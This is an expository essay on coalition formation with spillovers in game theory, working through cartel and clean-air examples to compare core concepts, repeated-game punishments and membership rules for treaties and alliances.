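# Coalition formation with spillovers, and how promises and punishments keep coalitions stable in repeated games

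## Coalitions, spillovers and repeated play

Coalition formation is the part of game theory that studies how players form groups that act together. Firms join cartels, countries sign environmental treaties and customs unions, and politicians gather into parties. In most of these cases a group's payoff depends partly on people outside it. A cartel that cuts production raises the price for rivals that never joined, and a country that refuses to sign a clean-air treaty still benefits from the cleaner air. Predicting which groups will form therefore requires knowing how each group's payoff depends on the way everyone else has divided up, not only how much the group can earn by itself. A further question is what keeps those groups together once they exist.

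The literature mostly treats forming a coalition and enforcing its agreement as separate problems. Ray and Vohra's (2013) handbook survey, *Coalition Formation*, uses a cartel to distinguish them. In what they call the formation problem, the firms are still negotiating, and one that dislikes its share may threaten to stand alone. To know what that threat is worth, it must predict whether the remaining firms would form a smaller cartel without it. In the enforcement problem, the cartel is running, and each member can make extra money by selling more than it agreed to. The agreement's stability then depends on whether the other members' response would make cheating unprofitable.

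### Putting a number on a coalition

A coalition is a set of players who choose their actions together, and a player alone counts as a coalition of one. A coalition structure divides all the players into separate coalitions. Three players can divide in five ways: all together, all apart, or into a pair and a single player, who can be any of the three. Four players can divide in fifteen ways. The grand coalition contains all the players.

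John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded the field in 1944 with *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. They described a game by its characteristic function, which assigns each coalition S one number, v(S), the total payoff that S can secure for itself. One number is enough if payoffs are transferable, meaning that members can pass them to each other freely, usually as money. A pair worth 16 can then split that total in any way, such as 8 and 8 or 10 and 6. If members can't make such transfers, the game's description has to include every combination of payoffs that the coalition could give them.

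The best-known use of these numbers is the core. Suppose the grand coalition N, which contains all n players, divides its total v(N) so that player i gets xᵢ. A coalition S blocks this division if v(S) is larger than the sum of its members' shares, because its members could then do better on their own. The core is the set of divisions (x₁, …, xₙ) that no coalition blocks. Aumann (1961), in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, credits Donald Gillies with the first explicit definition and describes core outcomes as those "from which there is no tendency to move away". The core can be empty. For example, if any two of three players can seize a whole prize, then however the three divide it, some pair would do better by cutting out the third.

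All of this requires a definition of v(S), which is hard to give when S's earnings depend on what outsiders do. Von Neumann and Morgenstern defined v(S) as what S can guarantee itself no matter what the outsiders do. This worst-case assumption is reasonable in zero-sum games, where outsiders gain exactly what S loses, and Ray (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Coalition Formation*, points out that more than 400 of the 740 pages of von Neumann and Morgenstern's book deal with such games. The assumption is strange in other settings. For example, a firm that leaves a cartel has no particular reason to expect its old partners to ruin themselves just to hurt it.

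A characteristic function assigns each coalition a single payoff. Thrall and Lucas (1963), in *N‐person games in partition function form*, replaced it with a partition function v(S, π), which gives coalition S a total payoff for each coalition structure π that contains it. They worked out the results for games of up to three players. In the definition used by Macho-Stadler, Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein (2017), in *Extensions of the Shapley value for Environments with Externalities*, a game has no spillovers if v(S, π) is the same for every structure π that contains S. The payoff then depends only on S, so a characteristic function is enough to describe the game. Researchers took a while to apply partition functions to the question of which groups form. Ray and Vohra (1999), in *A Theory of Endogenous Coalition Structures*, remark that the early papers largely adapted existing solution concepts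 to the new setting.

To calculate payoffs, Ray and Vohra treat each coalition as one player. Members agree on actions that suit them jointly, but separate coalitions make no agreements with each other. The payoffs are those of a Nash equilibrium among the coalitions, in which no coalition can do better by changing its own actions while the others keep theirs.

A spillover, or externality, is the change in outsiders' payoffs when a coalition forms or grows. It is positive if the outsiders gain and negative if they lose, and this difference strongly affects which coalitions last. Eyckmans and Finus (2009) give output cartels, price cartels and public-good agreements as typical positive cases. A customs union can have negative spillovers because it sets tariffs on outside goods to suit its members, so outside exporters may sell less or get a lower price.

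### Three firms choosing output

Ray and Vohra's 1999 paper opens with a simple example of Cournot competition, in which three identical firms sell the same product and each chooses how much to produce. The price falls as total output rises and, in suitable units, exceeds the cost of making one unit by 12 minus total output.

Suppose the firms have formed k separate groups. If the other groups produce Y in total, a group that produces q earns q(12 − Y − q), which is largest at q = (12 − Y)/2. When all k groups choose this way at once, each produces 12/(k+1), the margin over cost is also 12/(k+1), and each group earns 144/(k+1)².

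| Grouping | Output per group | Profit per group | Profit per firm | Industry profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cartel of three | 6 | 36 | 12 | 36 |
| A pair against a single firm | 4 | 16 | 8, 8 and 16 | 32 |
| Three separate firms | 3 | 9 | 9 | 27 |

The formula doesn't include the number of firms in a group. A unit costs the same whichever firm makes it, so a two-firm group gains nothing from its second factory and competes exactly as a single firm would. Abe and Funaki (2018), in *The Projective Core of Symmetric Games with Externalities*, treat such games, where a coalition's total payoff depends only on the number of coalitions, as a separate class.

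When two of three separate firms merge, the third firm's profit rises from 9 to 16, which is a positive spillover. The merging firms' combined profit falls from 18 to 16.

Salant, Switzer and Reynolds (1980), in *Losses from Merger*, explain why the pair loses money by merging. If the third firm held its output at 3, the pair would cut its own output from 6 to 4.5 and earn 20.25 instead of 18. But once the pair produces less, the third firm finds it profitable to produce more, and the two sides settle at 4 each, where the pair earns 16. So the pair gains 2.25 by coordinating and then loses 4.25 to its rival's expansion. It can't avoid the loss by going back to 6, because with the rival at 3 it would always want to cut again. In this model, with linear demand and constant unit costs, a merger of less than 80 percent of an industry always loses money, and two firms out of three are below that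 threshold.

The worst-case number can mislead badly, as the same three firms show. Under von Neumann and Morgenstern's definition, a lone firm is worth 0, because the other two could flood the market and push the price down to cost. A pair is worth 0 for the same reason. Every division of the cartel's 36 is then in the core, including one that gives some firm nothing. Ray and Vohra call the idea that such a firm would not object "clearly absurd".

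With a partition function, a lone firm is worth 16 if the other two stay paired and 9 if they split. Lucas and Maceli (1977), in *Discrete Partition Function Games*, value a lone player at the lowest payoff it gets under any grouping of the others, which here is 9. That is still pessimistic, but it assumes that the rivals pursue their own profits. An equal share of the cartel's profit is 12, so whether a firm should leave depends on whether it expects the other two to stay paired or split.

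### Four regions sharing the air

In *Coalitional Power and Public Goods* (Ray and Vohra, 2001), the players are regions that share the same air. Each region chooses an amount of clean-up, z, at a cost to itself of z²/2. Every region benefits from the total clean-up, Z, so a region's payoff is Z − z²/2.

A region acting alone counts only its own benefit from each extra unit, and stops at z = 1. Now let s regions sign a binding agreement, one whose terms the signatories cannot break while it is in force. They count the benefit to all s members. Each member's clean-up is worth sz to the group and costs z²/2, and the difference is largest at z = s. The group as a whole then produces s × s = s². If the regions have divided into groups of sizes s₁, s₂, …, sₘ, a member of a group of size s earns

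(s₁² + s₂² + … + sₘ²) − s²/2.

With four regions there are five possible patterns.

| Grouping | Total clean-up | Payoff per region | All four regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 16 | 8 | 32 |
| Three and one | 10 | 5.5 in the group, 9.5 alone | 26 |
| Two pairs | 8 | 6 | 24 |
| A pair and two alone | 6 | 4 in the pair, 5.5 alone | 19 |
| All separate | 4 | 3.5 | 14 |

The spillover is again positive, and it is large. A lone region facing a group of three does one unit of work, gets ten units of clean air and earns 9.5, while each of the three earns 5.5.

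Unlike the firms, a group of regions has a best choice of z that doesn't depend on what anyone else does, so outsiders don't react when a group forms. Two regions that team up each gain, going from 3.5 to 4, whereas the merging firms' profits fell. But the two regions outside the pair gain more, each going from 3.5 to 5.5 without changing what they do.

In both cases the players earn the most in total when they all join together, 36 for the firms and 32 for the regions. Ray and Vohra wrote the 2001 paper partly to dispute a well-known argument, going back to Ronald Coase, that people who know all the relevant facts and can write binding contracts at no cost will bargain their way to the outcome with the largest total. A region that gets 8 in the grand coalition but 9.5 outside it has a reason to hold out, even if contracts cost nothing.

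### When nothing binds

The account so far treats agreements as binding without explaining why, though Ray mentions the law, social sanctions and repeated play itself as possible reasons. Repeated game theory instead studies when players without binding agreements will keep to a group's plan because of what they expect to happen in later periods.

Suppose the four regions can't sign an enforceable agreement, but they have talked and all intend to clean up 4 units each, which would give each region 8. If the other three keep to the plan, a region that cleans up z units gets 12 + z − z²/2, which is largest at z = 1, where it equals 12.5. Every region has the same incentive, so if they interact only once, all four choose 1 and each gets 3.5.

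If the regions meet every year, each has to weigh this year's gain against its later payoffs. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that weights next period's payoff against today's. With δ = 0.5, a payoff of 8 next year counts as 4 now. A player has a high δ if it is patient, if the periods are short, or if it thinks the relationship is likely to continue.

A history is the record of what everyone has done so far, and a plan for repeated play specifies what each player does after every possible history. The simplest plan that punishes breaches is the grim trigger, under which any breach ends cooperation for good. Here, each region cleans up 4 units as long as every region always has, and after any breach they all go back to 1 unit forever.

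Suppose one region defects. It earns 12.5 once and 3.5 in every later year. Weight the payoffs by δ and express them as an average per year, and defecting is worth

(1 − δ) × 12.5 + δ × 3.5 = 12.5 − 9δ.

Staying in is worth 8, so the threat deters a lone defector when 12.5 − 9δ ≤ 8, which means δ must be at least 1/2. A region that defects gains 4.5 now and loses 4.5 in each year afterwards. At δ = 1/2, the discounted value of those losses is 4.5, which equals the gain.

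A punishment that ends can also sustain cooperation, but the regions must be more patient. If they go back to cooperating after two years of punishment, the condition becomes δ + δ² ≥ 1, so δ must be at least about 0.62. With only one year of punishment, no δ below 1 is enough. The grim trigger also works for the three-firm cartel. Each firm produces 2 and earns 12. A firm that cheats raises its output to 4, earns 16 once and then earns 9 in each later period. No firm gains by cheating alone when δ is at least 4/7, or about 0.57.

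A threat deters only if the players would carry it out. Ali and Liu (2019), in *Coalitions in Repeated Games*, require a plan to be self-enforcing after every history, including those that never occur if everyone follows the plan. The grim trigger easily meets this requirement against lone defectors. Once cooperation has ended, each region expects the others to choose 1 whatever it does, and its own best choice is then also 1, so no region can do better by abandoning the punishment alone.

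Harsher threats are harder to believe. If the other three regions stopped cleaning up altogether, the defector would do its own single unit and earn 1 − 1/2 = 0.5, far less than 3.5. This 0.5 is its minmax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can force on a player that responds as well as it can (assuming that no region can choose negative clean-up by polluting on purpose). For a firm in the cartel, the minmax payoff is 0, because the other firms can flood the market. But a region that has stopped cleaning up in order to punish earns 1 that year, and it would earn 1.5 if it did one unit of its own. It will hold back only if the plan makes this worthwhile by later rewarding it for punishing or punishing it for shirking.

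No punishment can push a defector's later payoffs below its minmax payoff of 0.5 a year on average, because the region can always respond to whatever the others do. Replacing 3.5 with 0.5 in the calculation above gives 12.5 − 12δ ≤ 8, or δ ≥ 3/8. If δ is below 3/8, no threat from the other three regions will keep a single region cleaning up 4 units. If δ is between 3/8 and 1/2, the grim trigger is too weak, and whether cooperation can last depends on whether the regions can find a harsher punishment that they would actually carry out.

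If players are very patient, then under fairly mild conditions almost any feasible payoffs that give each player more than its minmax can be the outcome of some credible plan. This result, known as the folk theorem, and the thresholds of 1/2 and 4/7 all concern a player who defects alone. Ali and Liu show that symmetric plans such as the grim trigger typically fail once several players can defect together.

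## What a group that leaves should expect from everyone else

Whether it pays to leave a cartel or a clean-air agreement depends on how the remaining players react. Game theorists mostly use four forecasts of that reaction. The table gives the payoff each forecast implies for a single player who leaves a grand coalition whose members share equally.

| How the others react | A firm that leaves earns | A region that leaves earns |
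|---|---|---|
| They do their worst (alpha and beta) | 0 | 0.5 |
| They split into single players (gamma) | 9 | 3.5 |
| They stay together (delta) | 16 | 9.5 |
| They regroup in their own interest (recursive) | 9 | 9.5 |
| For comparison: nobody leaves | 12 | 8 |

The cartel survives unless the remaining firms would stay paired. The clean-air agreement survives if the other regions would split up or act to hurt the leaver as much as possible, and it fails under the other two forecasts. Unequal shares can't save either grand coalition where it fails, because three firms can't each get 16 out of 36, and four regions can't each get 9.5 out of 32. Larger groups have less to gain from leaving in these examples, since two firms that leave together earn 8 each, and regions that leave in twos or threes earn at most 6 each.

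### Outsiders who do their worst

Two worst-case versions of the core come from Aumann's work, and they differ in who has to commit first. A coalition blocks an outcome in the alpha sense if it has a joint action that gives all its members more than that outcome does, whatever the outsiders do. It blocks in the beta sense if, for every joint action the outsiders might take, it has some reply that gives all its members more. The alpha core and the beta core are the sets of outcomes that no coalition blocks in the corresponding sense. A joint action that works whatever the outsiders do is also a good reply to each of their actions, so any coalition that can block in the alpha sense can also block in the beta sense, and the beta core is contained in the alpha core.

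Suppose some traders get 5 under the current agreement. If they leave, they can take either of two roads, and the outsiders can close one road but not both. The traders earn 10 on an open road and nothing on a closed one. If they have to choose a road first, they can't guarantee themselves anything, so they don't block the agreement in the alpha sense. If they can see which road is open before they choose, they always earn 10, so they block it in the beta sense.

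The alpha and beta forecasts agree in the running examples because the outsiders' most harmful move is the same whatever the departing group does. The firms flood the market, and the regions stop cleaning up. Abe (2019), in *Stable Coalition Structures*, finds a wider class of cases where the forecasts agree. In that setting, outsiders can hurt a departing group only by regrouping. Both forecasts then give the same stable structures if the outsiders' most harmful reaction is always to split up completely or always to merge into one block.

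As the cartel example showed, the main objection is that outsiders have no reason to ruin themselves to punish a group that leaves. Ray and Vohra (1997) call such behaviour "bloodthirsty" in *Equilibrium Binding Agreements*, and add that no firm should sign for less than it can credibly expect after breaking off the talks. In a two-firm market with the numbers used here, each firm can expect 16, because the other then does best by competing normally. Yet the alpha core includes a deal that gives one firm 35 and the other 1.

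In the running examples, carrying out the threat would also hurt the remaining players. The two remaining firms would give up the 16 they could earn as a pair, and the three remaining regions would earn 1 each instead of 5.5.

One possible repair, studied in *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues, 2023), is a version of the core that counts only reactions that leave the outsiders no worse off than they were before the departure. In a cartel this can rule out every reaction. Once a departing firm produces 4, the other two can earn at most 16 between them, compared with 24 inside the cartel. The beta core is easier to defend in repeated play, where outsiders who punish can expect something in return later.

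### Splitting up or staying together

The gamma and delta forecasts concern only how the outsiders regroup, and each new grouping then plays the game normally. Both come from a 1983 paper by Sergiu Hart and Mordecai Kurz in which, as Abe describes it, every player names the coalition it wants to be in. Under the gamma rule, a coalition forms only if every player in it has named it, and otherwise those who named it end up alone. Under the delta rule, players who name the same coalition form a group even if some of its other members named a different one. Suppose two firms name the full cartel and the third names only itself. The gamma rule gives three separate firms, and the delta rule gives a pair and a single firm.

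Each rule gives a version of the core for departures from the grand coalition. In *A Farsighted Stable Set for Partition Function Games*, Chander (2015) traces the gamma core to a 1997 paper by Chander and Henry Tulkens. A division of the grand coalition's total is in the gamma core if every coalition S receives at least v(S, π), where π is the structure in which S forms and everyone outside it acts alone. For the delta core, π is instead the structure in which everyone outside S forms one coalition. For the three firms, the gamma core contains every division of the 36 that gives each firm at least 9, even unequal ones such as 9, 9 and 18. The delta core is empty for both the firms and the regions.

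Outsiders who stay together may still change what they do. When one region leaves, the other three stop counting its benefit from their clean-up, so each cuts its clean-up from 4 units to 3. The leaver therefore earns 9.5, instead of the 12.5 it would have earned if they had kept to 4.

With positive spillovers, a leaver does best if the others stay together, as the delta forecast assumes, and worst if they split up completely, as the gamma forecast assumes. With negative spillovers, the order is reversed. The choice between the forecasts matters a lot, and neither is obviously right. The remaining two firms would rather split up, since each earns 9 alone and 8 in the pair. But the remaining three regions would rather stay together, since each earns 5.5 that way and 3.5 if they split.

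Chander acknowledges that this assumption has been controversial and defends it with a model of repeated negotiation. The players meet and decide who will join with whom. If any group forms and goes ahead, the talks end and the grouping is permanent. If everyone ends up alone, the talks start again in the next period. A group that doesn't include everyone can therefore either go ahead and keep what it has for good, or dissolve and reopen the talks. Chander proves that sufficiently patient players will dissolve the group if they expect the next round to end with everyone agreeing.

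The three regions would earn 5.5 in every period if they went ahead without the fourth. If they dissolve, they earn 3.5 for one period and 8 in each period after that, for an average of 3.5(1 − δ) + 8δ. This is better than 5.5 if δ is above 4/9, in which case the fourth region gains nothing by holding out. Chander points out that the threat to dissolve is credible, because once the fourth region has refused, the other three are better off dissolving.

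I think the weak point is the rule about when talks end. In this model, a partial agreement ends the negotiation permanently, but total disagreement lets it continue. If the three regions could sign their own agreement and keep talking to the fourth, they would have no reason to drop to 3.5 in the meantime.

The argument also depends on what the players expect from the next round. Suppose everyone expects the talks to end with the same region outside every time. If the other three dissolved, they would get 3.5 for one period and then go back to 5.5, so they go ahead without the hold-out, which earns 9.5. This is also an equilibrium of Chander's game, so the model gives a reason why the other three might split up but doesn't rule out their staying together.

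### Working out the reaction

Ray and Vohra argue that the remaining players' reaction to a group leaving should be derived rather than assumed. In their model, all the players start in one negotiating room, and any group may leave permanently to negotiate in its own room. Players can make binding agreements only with others in the same room. A group considering leaving should work out which agreements would last afterwards, given that its own members and the players left behind might split again.

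They do this by starting from the smallest groups:

1. When all the players are alone, nobody can split any further, so the stable outcomes are the ordinary Nash equilibria.
2. Next come the structures that can break up only into single players. An outcome there is stable if each coalition is doing the best it can against the others and nobody would gain by causing the break-up.
3. The same test applies to larger and larger coalitions, up to the grand coalition. A group can block only by moving to a finer structure that has already passed the test, and all of its members must gain strictly.

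Outcomes that pass this test are called equilibrium binding agreements. Ray and Vohra prove that checking equal shares is enough to find the stable coalition structures when players are identical and can transfer payoffs, and spillovers are positive.

If one firm leaves the cartel, the other two each earn 8 if they stay together and 9 if they split up. They therefore split up, and the firm that left earns 9. Each firm earns 12 in the cartel, so none leaves.

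The case of four regions is closer. If one region leaves, the other three get 5.5 each. If one of these three also left, the last two would stay together, because they earn 4 each as a pair and 3.5 each apart. The second leaver would then get 5.5, the same as before. Ray and Vohra require a strict gain for blocking, so the three stay together. The first leaver gets 9.5, and the grand coalition fails.

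If regions left when they were indifferent, the group of three would shrink to two. The first leaver would then get only 5.5, and the grand coalition would hold. Whether it holds in this example therefore depends on the tie-breaking rule, and a tiny gain or loss from independence would break the tie.

With five firms in the same market, an equal share of the cartel's profit is 7.2. A firm that leaves would earn 16 if the other four stayed together and 4 if they all split up, which are the two standard reactions. The derived reaction is that the four split into two pairs. They would earn only 4 each by staying together, and any two of them could do better by leaving as a pair. Each firm in a pair then earns 4.5, and the lone firm earns 9. The pairs last because a firm that left its partner would end up with 4, since the other pair would break up as well. The first firm to leave can therefore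 expect 9, which is more than its share of 7.2, so the cartel fails.

The lone firm's plan relies on a second departure that it can't order, so Ray and Vohra require any followers to have their own reason to leave. If the followers went back to the structure they had left, it would have to be unstable, and at least one of them would have to want to leave it again for the same final structure. The group of four meets this condition because any pair inside it would gain by leaving.

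Ray and Vohra studied this kind of market with two to nine firms and found that the full cartel is stable only with two, three, four or nine. It survives when the intermediate groupings are unstable, because a departure then sets off a collapse that also hurts those who left. They found a similar pattern in a public-goods model where only the largest group pays for the good. In one version, everyone cooperates only if the number of players is a power of two.

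Ray and Vohra's method assumes that a group will leave if it likes even one of the stable outcomes that could follow. They also considered more pessimistic versions, and they show that inefficient agreements can arise even when only one outcome could follow, so that result doesn't depend on optimism. A bigger limitation is that coalitions can split but never merge with outsiders. They concede that this leaves out the obvious possibility that players renegotiate. Their later work derives the others' reaction from explicit bargaining, in which players take turns making offers.

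The recursive core applies the same reasoning to a partition function, but lets the outsiders merge as well as split. When S leaves, the remaining players face a smaller game in which S's choice is fixed. S expects them to reach an outcome in the core of that game. We find that core in the same way, using still smaller games. If it is empty, S treats any grouping of the remaining players as possible. In the two running examples, this gives the same answers as Ray and Vohra's method, 9 for the firm and 9.5 for the region.

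### Departures that would not last

Even without spillovers, a departing group has to predict what its own members will do next. In an example from Chander's *An Infinitely Farsighted Stable Set* (2015), two smoky factories and a laundry can earn $40,000 together. They are considering a deal that gives the first factory $5,250, the second $9,750 and the laundry $25,000. The second factory and the laundry could instead leave, earn $36,000 as a pair, and split it so that the factory gets $10,000 and the laundry $26,000.

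But that would leave the first factory alone with $3,000. The two factories can earn $15,000 together, so the first could offer the second $11,000 and keep $4,000. The second factory would accept. The laundry would then be alone with $24,000, less than it had in the original deal, so a laundry that looked ahead would not have left.

Chander's definition of a credible deviation is meant to deal with this. A deviation upsets a division of the total if some coalition can secure its part of the deviation by itself and make all its members better off by switching. A deviation is credible if no credible deviation upsets it. This is circular, so Chander looks for a set of deviations in which none upsets another and every deviation outside the set is upset by one inside it. Members of a departing group may join up with the players they left, which Ray and Vohra's method does not allow. However, Chander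 sets out the definition for games without spillovers, so it doesn't cover how outsiders' regrouping would change the payoffs.

### Players who expect no reaction

Most people deciding whether to leave a group probably don't think through a chain of future break-ups. Bonifacio, Fonseca-Mairena and Neme (2025), in *Coalitional stability under myopic expectations and externalities*, study players who look only at the immediate result of their move. Coalitions the move doesn't touch stay as they are, and abandoned partners end up alone. For a player leaving the grand coalition, this assumption is the same as the gamma forecast, with payoffs of 9 for the firm and 3.5 for the region.

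In their model the players rank whole coalition structures, and stability isn't guaranteed. With three players, for example, it can happen that whichever pair forms, one of its members and the third player would rather form a different pair. Bonifacio and colleagues look for a condition that rules such cycles out. It has two parts:

- All the players agree on which structures are the best few, though not necessarily on their order. Every player ranks every structure in this top set above every structure outside it.
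- If the top set has more than one structure, then for any two of them, A and B, some coalition in A consists entirely of players who are in different coalitions under B and who all prefer A.

Suppose that four countries could form two rival alliances, 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. Each country would most like its own pair to be the only alliance. Its second choice is for the other pair to be the only alliance, and it ranks every other possibility lower, including an arms race between the two. The top set has two structures, and both are stable. If 1 and 2 have allied, 3 and 4 won't form a second alliance, because that would start the arms race, and 1 and 2 don't want to dissolve theirs.

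When the condition holds, Bonifacio and colleagues prove that the core is exactly the top set, so at least one stable structure exists. This remains true if abandoned partners can regroup however they like. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The three firms don't satisfy it, because each firm's favourite structure is the one where the other two pair up, but the cartel still survives under this forecast.

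The condition also doesn't guarantee that the players will reach a stable structure. In one five-player example, everyone's favourite structure has two pairs and a single player. Players who form one coalition at a time may never reach it, because neither pair wants to go through the stage where only one pair has formed.

Bonifacio and colleagues get stronger results if players care first about their own coalition and consider the others only when comparing structures in which their own is the same. The condition then leaves exactly one stable structure, which the players can always reach by forming one coalition at a time. With these preferences, the stable structures are also the same whether players expect the best reaction or the worst.

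Whether a firm or region would rather be alone than in the grand coalition depends on how everyone else is grouped.

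## How the direction of the spillover affects which groups last

A simple way to study membership is to let every player choose a group at the same time, then look for groupings in which nobody wants to switch groups alone. As under the delta forecast, each player takes the others' memberships as given but expects their output or clean-up to adjust. If outsiders gain when a group grows, members are tempted to leave, and groups tend to stay small. If outsiders lose, they want to join, and the outcome depends on whether the members can refuse them.

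### Nobody wants out and nobody wants in

Under the standard test, from *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983), a cartel is stable if no member would earn more by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would earn more by joining (external stability).

In one cartel model, some of the identical firms in a market set the price together, and the rest take that price as given and produce as much as is profitable. The cartel holds back output to keep the price up, so an outsider sells more at the same price and always earns more than a member. The cartel can still last, because a firm that leaves pushes the price down, which can cost it more than it gains by selling more.

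d'Aspremont and colleagues use this to prove that a stable cartel always exists if the number of firms is finite. Start with a "cartel" of one firm. It has no reason to give up its role, since it could always choose the competitive price. If no second firm wants to join, the search is over. If one does, then a member of the two-firm cartel doesn't want to leave, so that cartel is internally stable, and the same question arises for a third firm. The search stops either at a size that nobody else wants to join or when every firm is in.

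In one worked example, the only stable cartel size is three whenever the market has at least four firms. With ten firms, and each firm's profit under competition set at 100, a member of the three-firm cartel earns 102.3 and an outsider earns 104.7. A member that left would earn 102.0, and an outsider that joined would earn 104.2, so neither gains by switching. If all ten firms joined, each could earn 133.3. With infinitely many tiny firms, one firm's departure doesn't affect the price, and no cartel is stable.

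The three firms choosing output do worse. A member gains by leaving either the full cartel or a pair, so only the arrangement with three separate firms passes the test.

### Who decides on admission

Finus and McGinty (2015), in *The Anti-paradox of Cooperation*, describe this test as a game in which each player announces "in" or "out". A group is stable if the announcements that form it are a Nash equilibrium. Only one group can form, and any player can join it.

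Yi's *Stable coalition structures with externalities* (1997) compares three rules that allow several groups to form. Under open membership, players may join any group they like. Under coalition unanimity, a group forms only if everyone in it agrees, so its members can turn others away. Under Ray and Vohra's equilibrium binding agreements, groups can split but not merge.

Eyckmans, Finus and Mallozzi (2012), in *A New Class of Welfare Maximizing Stable Sharing Rules*, conclude from Yi's work and related surveys that typically only small groups are stable when spillovers are positive, while most models with negative spillovers predict the grand coalition. The prediction for negative spillovers depends more on the admission rule than this summary suggests, as the alliance example below shows.

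### Positive spillovers and the limit of three

Suppose that s of n regions sign a clean-air agreement and the others act alone. A signatory earns s²/2 + n − s. If it leaves and the other signatories stay together, it earns (s − 1)² + n − s + 1/2. Its gain from leaving is the difference:

(s² − 4s + 3)/2 = (s − 1)(s − 3)/2.

The number of regions cancels out, and a signatory gains by leaving a group of size s exactly when (s − 1)(s − 3) is positive. The gain is negative for a group of two, zero for a group of three and positive for any larger group, so no group larger than three lasts, however many regions there are.

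With eight regions, the payoffs are as follows.

| Signatories | Each signatory earns | Each outsider earns | A signatory that leaves earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.5 | – |
| 2 | 8 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 13.5 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 12 | 19.5 | 13.5 |
| 8 | 32 | – | 49.5 |

A region in a group of three is indifferent about leaving, so no region strictly gains by joining a group of two, and a group of two also passes the test. Finus and McGinty assume that an indifferent player joins, which leaves three as the only stable size here. A group of three raises the eight regions' total payoff from 60 to 96, while full cooperation would give 256. With a hundred regions, a group of three would achieve about 0.1 percent of the possible gain.

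Carraro and Siniscalco (1993) and Barrett (1994) used this kind of test to explain why countries sign so few ambitious environmental treaties. In their models, identical countries choose whether to sign a single treaty. The signatories choose their clean-up to maximise their joint payoff, while each outsider maximises its own. Barrett also lets the signatories commit to their clean-up before the outsiders choose. Both papers conclude that stable treaties achieve little, which Barrett called the "paradox of cooperation". As Finus and McGinty explain, a stable treaty either has few members, or has many but improves only slightly on what countries would have done anyway. The test assumes that signatories keep their word, so a treaty that countries enforce by punishing each other year after year must also deter signatories from breaking it.

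In the regional example, the group of three with five lone regions is stable only if there can be just one treaty. If several groups can form, two of the lone regions could pair up and go from 13.5 to 14 each. The limit of three still applies to every group, because a region benefits from the other groups' clean-up whether or not it leaves its own. But the eight regions can divide into groups of three, three and two, and then no region gains by moving alone. Each region in the groups of three earns 17.5 and each in the pair earns 20, for a total of 145. The total is 96 with a single group of three and 256 if all eight regions cooperate.

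Requiring consent can do more. Suppose a treaty takes effect only if all eight regions sign, and lapses if any one withdraws. A region that leaves then gets 7.5 instead of 49.5. That is less than the 32 it gets by staying, so no region gains by leaving alone. *Membership Rules and Stability of Coalition Structures in Positive Externality Games* (Finus and Rundshagen, 2009) compares six sets of membership rules and finds more generally that agreements are easier to sustain if members control admission, and become easier to sustain as the rules require more consent.

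The problem, as with the gamma forecast, is that the remaining regions would rather sign a new treaty than split up. Requiring members' consent doesn't always lead to full cooperation either. *Endogenous Formation of Research Coalitions with Spillovers* covers firms whose research also benefits outsiders. These firms form more concentrated groups when members can exclude others than when membership is open, but the grand coalition is rarely an equilibrium under either rule.

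### When players differ

Finus and McGinty dispute the long-held view among researchers that differences between countries would make stable treaties even smaller, because some members would get less than their fair share of the gains. If members can pay each other, a group can be made internally stable when its total payoff is at least the sum of what each member would earn by being the only one to leave. The group pays each member that amount and divides the remainder. Eyckmans and colleagues show that, with positive spillovers, this sharing rule stabilises the group that gives all players, members and outsiders together, the highest total payoff among the groups that can be made stable.

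Payments can't keep the four identical regions together, but they can if only one of the four benefits from clean air. Suppose that region gains the usual 1 per unit and the other three gain nothing. Without a treaty, the region that benefits does one unit of clean-up and earns 0.5, and the others do nothing and earn 0. If all four sign, each does one unit, for a total benefit of 4 and a total cost of 2, which leaves 2 to share. The region that benefits would get 0.5 by leaving, and each of the others would get 0, so 0.5 is enough to keep everyone in. The region that benefits could pay the others 0.8 each, which would leave them with 0.3 each and itself with 1.1.

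Free-riding disappears in this example because the three regions that could leave don't value what they would get for free. Finus and McGinty find that very uneven benefits and costs can make even a worldwide agreement stable, sometimes with very large gains. This can happen without payments if the countries that benefit most from clean-up can also do it most cheaply.

### Negative spillovers and the firm left outside

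In *Endogenous Structures of Association in Oligopolies* (Bloch, 1995), firms form alliances to cut their costs and then compete with each other in the market. The alliances could be research joint ventures or groups that adopt a common standard. Unlike the members of a cartel, the partners don't coordinate their output.

In the simplest version, a firm's unit cost falls by 1 for every member of its alliance, counting itself. Let n be the number of firms, and let A be the gap between the highest price any buyer would pay and the unit cost before these savings. A firm in an alliance of size a then produces

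(A + (n + 1)a − the sum of the squared alliance sizes)/(n + 1),

and its profit is the square of this output. The sum of squares appears because each of the a members of an alliance saves a, which makes a² for the whole alliance. Adding up over all alliances gives the total cost savings in the industry. A firm gains from its own savings and loses from its competitors'.

The part of the formula that depends on the alliances, (n + 1)a minus the sum of squares, is an index of a firm's competitive position. The table gives this index for five firms, along with profits when A = 17.

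| Alliances | Index in the larger alliance | Profit | Index in the smaller alliance | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate firms | 1 | 9 | – | – |
| Three and two | 5 | 13.4 | −1 | 7.1 |
| Four and one | 7 | 16 | −11 | 1 |
| All five | 5 | 13.4 | – | – |

The spillover is negative. When four of the separate firms form a coalition, the fifth firm's profit falls from 9 to 1 because its four rivals now have much lower costs than it does. If A were 11 or less, the fifth firm would stop producing.

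Under open membership, the fifth firm joins, and its profit rises to 13.4. The other four can't keep it out, and each one's profit falls from 16 to 13.4. Yi (1998), in *Endogenous formation of joint ventures with efficiency gains*, proves that under fairly general conditions a firm always gains by moving to an alliance at least as large as its own. Any division into two or more alliances is therefore unstable, and all the firms end up in a single alliance.

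If membership requires consent, the four firms refuse to admit the fifth. Admitting it would lower each member's unit cost by 1 but the fifth firm's by 4, since it would gain four partners and they would each gain only one. Yi uses a version from Bloch's *Sequential Formation of Coalitions in Games with Externalities and Fixed Payoff Division* (1996), in which firms propose alliances one after another. The result is an alliance of four with one firm shut out.

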